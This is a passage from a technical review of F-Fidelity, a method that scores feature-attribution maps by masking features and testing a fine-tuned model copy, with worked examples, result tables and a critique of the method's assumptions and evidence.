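Their solution, robust fidelity, removes only a random part of the features in question. Let $R_i^+$ be a random sample containing a share $\alpha^+$ of the explanation, and $R_i^-$ a random sample containing a share $\alpha^-$ of everything else. Then

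$$\text{RFid}^{\pm} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(f(x_i\setminus R_i^{\pm})=y_i\big)\Big]$$

The tester estimates the probability $P$ by drawing many samples. If both shares are 1, the measure is plain fidelity. Smaller shares keep the input more familiar but make the test less informative. If both are zero, every map scores zero.

### The fine-tuned copy and the limit on removal

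Robust fidelity still relies on the original model, which may fail even when only a few features are missing. F-Fidelity therefore replaces $f$ with a copy $\tilde{f}$ that has had further training on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their features masked at random:

$$\text{FFid}^{\pm} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(\tilde{f}(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(\tilde{f}(x_i\setminus R_i^{\pm})=y_i\big)\Big]$$

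It also limits the samples to the amount of masking in that training. If the input has $d$ features and the tester intends to remove a share $\alpha$, the shares become

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{d-s}\right)$$

Suppose an input has 1,000 features, the limit $\beta$ is 10%, and the tester wants to remove half of a 400-feature explanation. Half is 200 features, but the limit is 100, so $\alpha^+$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. For $\text{FFid}^-$, the test removes 100 of the other 600 features instead of 300. With these default settings, the limit applies to $\text{FFid}^+$ whenever the explanation covers more than a fifth of the input.

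The limit corrects a weakness of plain fidelity, which gives the best possible $\text{Fid}^+$ to an explanation that includes the whole input. F-Fidelity removes a random 100 of the 1,000 features in such an explanation, so it scores no better than random removal. The limit doesn't correct this weakness in $\text{FFid}^-$, because there are no features outside the explanation to remove.

But the limit also changes what the test measures. If an explanation has 50 features, $\text{Fid}^-$ tests whether those 50 are enough for a correct prediction. $\text{FFid}^-$ leaves at least 900 features visible, so it only tests whether the model still predicts correctly without a small random part of the features outside the explanation.

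Redundancy is also harder to deal with when the test removes only part of the explanation. Suppose ten features carry the same information, the model needs only one of them, and a 200-feature explanation includes all ten. Plain fidelity removes all 200 features, so accuracy falls. F-Fidelity removes 100 of them at random, and the chance of removing all ten copies is less than one in a thousand. Accuracy hardly changes, even though the explanation correctly identified all the evidence.

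### Adding noise so that the correct order is known

To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues started with a map from an established attribution method and made five progressively noisier versions of it. A good test should rank the six maps from least to most noisy. They scored the maps at 19 explanation sizes, from 5% to 95% of the input, and took the area under each curve. They calculated the rank correlation between the amount of noise and the score. When important features are removed, the ideal correlation is −1, because the fall in accuracy should shrink as the noise grows.

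The table gives some of the results. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. PAM contains sensor recordings of human activities, and Boiler contains recordings for detecting mechanical faults. An LSTM is a recurrent network, and LayerCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM. For time series and text, integrated gradients produced the starting maps.

| Data and network | Starting map | Plain fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
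|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PAM, LSTM | Integrated gradients | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
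| PAM, convolutional | Integrated gradients | 0.78 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Boiler, LSTM | Integrated gradients | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SST2, LSTM | Integrated gradients | −1.00 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SST2, transformer | Integrated gradients | −0.94 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity has the best or joint best result in every row, but its results for Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100 are weak. With only six maps, a random order would reach −0.60 or lower about 12% of the time, and −0.26 or lower about a third of the time.

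Robust fidelity did just as well in the other eight rows without fine-tuning, so most of the improvement over plain fidelity seems to come from removing small random samples. Fine-tuning made a clear difference for the two smooth maps on CIFAR-100 and in one test that keeps the important features, on Boiler with the LSTM. The ideal correlation in that test is +1, and the results were 0.22 for plain fidelity, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for robust fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On both image datasets, all four tests gave the correct order when they kept the important features.

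On text, plain fidelity was nearly as good as the other tests. For BoolQ, the published tables give plain fidelity a correlation of +1.00, which would mean an exactly reversed order, but a minus sign is probably missing. The same tables give +1.00 for the test that keeps the important words, and −1.00 for the correlation between the two tests. If both tests had ranked the maps from most to least noisy, the correlation between them would be +1.00.

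### Why the simpler tests failed on Grad-CAM

The likely problem with plain fidelity is the damage done by scattered black pixels. Blacking out a random 10% of the pixels reduced the original ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.23% to 41.81%. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a solid region, and adding noise to the map scatters them across the image. The noisier maps may therefore have lowered accuracy more because their masks did more to disrupt a network that had never seen such images.

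This can't explain ROAR's result, because ROAR trains on the masked images. The blurriness bias can't either, since Song and colleagues found that ROAR favours smoother maps, and that would have put the original Grad-CAM map first. Mask leakage from the solid regions fits better. It lowers a map's score when the tester removes the top pixels and raises it when they are kept, and the least noisy map did look worst in one test and best in the other. In a later comparison, Zheng and colleagues computed maps for the correct label. If they did the same here, the masks could have depended on the label directly.

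The ROAR results may also come from a simplified version of the procedure. The published times for two attribution methods on Tiny-ImageNet are 7,378 seconds for ROAR and 4,026 for F-Fidelity. The ROAR time includes only one retraining per attribution method, whereas Hooker and colleagues retrain for every removal fraction. With 19 explanation sizes, the two attribution methods would need 38 trainings, or about 30 hours at the published speed. F-Fidelity would then save far more time than the published times indicate. But if the correlations also came from one retrained network per attribution method, they don't measure how well the full ROAR procedure would have done.

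### What the noise experiment assumes

The experiment assumes only that the starting map is better than random, so that adding noise makes it worse on average. Even that can be in doubt, because signed integrated gradients did no better than random removal in the original ROAR experiments. If a starting map is worse than random for a particular model, adding noise improves it, and a test that returns the expected order is wrong.

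In their graph experiments, Zheng and colleagues could start from a more reliable explanation, because a known pattern of links determined each label. They removed some links from this pattern, added some irrelevant ones, and counted how many links then differed from the original. They compared this count with the robust fidelity score for removing important links. The correlation was between −0.99 and −1 in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth it was +1.00, so the test ranked the explanations in reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this type of network generalised poorly on the task. It may also have relied on something other than the known pattern, in which case the pattern was the wrong explanation for that network.

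A more serious problem is that noise changes the shape of a map as well as its quality. For example, an explanation might be a solid block of 100 pixels in an image of 1,000. F-Fidelity removes 50 of them, half of the block. During fine-tuning, a random mask covering 10% of the image would usually hide between 5 and 15 pixels of such a block. The test stays within its limit for the whole image, but fine-tuning almost certainly never hid so many pixels in one place. With a very noisy map, the 50 missing pixels are spread across the image, which is much closer to the fine-tuning masks.

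The less noisy map may therefore lower accuracy more even if it is no more faithful, because its mask is less familiar or because the model can't infer the missing content from neighbouring pixels. In this experiment, that effect would help F-Fidelity produce the expected order. A useful control would be to add noise to a smooth blob in a random position. If F-Fidelity still ranked the smoothest version first, its ranking would reflect smoothness.

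The experiment also tests only whether F-Fidelity can rank versions of the same map, while in practice people want to compare different methods. Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the plain gradient on Tiny-ImageNet, where Grad-CAM did better on both $\text{FFid}^+$ (0.229 against 0.202) and $\text{FFid}^-$ (0.055 against 0.105). It also did better on a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, although there they fine-tuned the copy on images that included the test images. They take these results as confirmation because Grad-CAM's maps are more focused, but a focused map isn't necessarily faithful.

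### How close the copy stays to the original

In the published algorithm, both terms of $\text{FFid}^+$ and $\text{FFid}^-$ are computed with the fine-tuned copy, so the original model affects the score only through the attribution maps. F-Fidelity therefore shares ROAR's problem of testing one model's explanations on another model. The problem is milder here because the copy starts from the original's weights and is the same for every attribution method.

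The table shows how fine-tuning changed accuracy, in percent, with the default limit of 10%.

| Data and network | Original, intact inputs | Original, 10% masked | Copy, intact inputs | Copy, 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.23 | 41.81 | 73.10 | 72.97 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 50.25 | 39.87 | 46.91 | 47.30 |
| Boiler, LSTM | 80.14 | 61.53 | 77.22 | 73.19 |
| Boiler, convolutional | 82.22 | 57.92 | 86.39 | 63.89 |
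| SST2, LSTM | 82.45 | 79.82 | 82.68 | 79.24 |
| SST2, transformer | 80.85 | 73.28 | 80.73 | 78.90 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the ResNet's loss of accuracy on masked images without changing its accuracy on intact ones. It made little difference to the LSTM on SST2, which was already robust. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first checking how much random masking lowers accuracy, and using a simpler test if the drop is small. This is sensible, but random masks may lower accuracy less than the masks an attribution method produces.

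On intact inputs, the copy of the vision transformer was 3.3 points less accurate than the original, and the copy of the convolutional network on Boiler was 4.2 points more accurate, so both copies make different predictions from the originals on some inputs. Fine-tuning the ResNet took 100 passes through the data, as many as its original training. Raising $\beta$ made the ResNet copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original's predictions, so 10% was a compromise.

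Even a copy with the same accuracy may rely on different features. In the earlier two-feature example, the deployed model used only feature 2, not the more accurate feature 1. Fine-tuning sometimes hides feature 2, which can lead the copy to use feature 1 instead. If it does, removing feature 2 no longer lowers the copy's accuracy, although it would lower the original's by 30 points. The faithful map would then score zero.

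Zheng and colleagues argue that random masking acts like dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, and leaves the main boundaries between classes in place. They also show that Grad-CAM maps of the original model and the fine-tuned copy highlight similar regions. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can look alike even when the networks are very different. A stronger check would be to give both models inputs with the same few features masked and compare how their outputs change, at least where the original can still handle the masked inputs.

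Under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the masks would be valid for testing attributions for the fine-tuned copy, whose training covered them, but not for the original model. A developer can avoid this problem by deploying the fine-tuned copy and computing the maps from it, so that the maps and the test concern the same model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar took this approach with text.

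### Finding the size of an explanation

Attribution methods usually give continuous scores, so the tester has to decide how many top-ranked features count as the explanation. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the curve of $\text{FFid}^+$ against explanation size shows how many features belong to the most influential group.

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, a digit covers 250 of them, and the map ranks all the digit's pixels first. Every digit pixel matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. With the default settings, the number of digit pixels that the test removes depends on the explanation size as follows:

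| Explanation size | Pixels removed | Digit pixels removed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25 |

The score rises until the explanation reaches 200 pixels, stays level until 250, which is the size of the digit, and then falls because the sample includes more and more background.

If the digit covered only 150 pixels, the score would rise until 150, stay level until 200 and then fall. The level part would begin at the digit's size and end at $\beta d/\alpha$, which depends on the tester's settings. The tester can tell the two corners apart by repeating the test with another value of $\beta$, which moves only the second.

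The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The features fall into groups of fixed size, and accuracy depends only on how many features in each group are visible.
- Seeing one more feature from a higher group is worth at least as much as seeing any number from lower groups.
- The map comes from exact Shapley values, which in this setting rank the groups correctly.
- The copy predicts as well as the visible features allow, as long as the test stays within the limit.

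Photographs don't fit the first assumption well. It implies that losing 100 scattered pixels of an object does the same damage as losing 100 adjacent ones, but a network can often infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours. The third assumption means a tester can't use the curve both to find the explanation size and to check the map. If the map is poor, a corner in the curve may be unrelated to the features the model uses.

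The researchers checked the theorem on coloured handwritten digits, which they rescaled to cover 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the image. The curves had roughly the predicted shape, but with gradual bends instead of sharp corners. The test is a favourable case because the digit stands out from the background. It also treats the whole digit as the explanation, although a classifier may need only a few strokes.

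### Evidence from other researchers

Most of the evidence for F-Fidelity comes from the people who designed it. Later papers discuss the same problem but mainly offer other solutions. *ICE* (2026) notes that F-Fidelity handles out-of-distribution inputs by fine-tuning, whereas ICE controls for them in the design of the test. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, 2026) fills the masked regions with a diffusion model and reports judgements that differ significantly from those of earlier tests. This is further evidence that the choice of masking method affects the results, but it doesn't establish that the new judgements are more accurate.

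Cai (2026) recommends restricted fine-tuning because it preserves the model's characteristics with minimal changes. Cai and colleagues adjust only the last layer, which keeps the copy closer to the original than F-Fidelity does. However, their approach requires a separate adjustment for each attribution method, so it can reintroduce mask leakage. A tester could instead adjust only the last layer on random masks, though the frozen layers might still respond badly to missing pixels.

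The noise experiment can show that a test gives consistent results, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that a consistent test may still measure the wrong thing. The networks that Zhang and colleagues built by hand would allow a more direct check, because the pixels those networks use are known exactly. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of such a network on random masks, see whether it still uses the same pixels, and compare F-Fidelity's ranking with the correct one.
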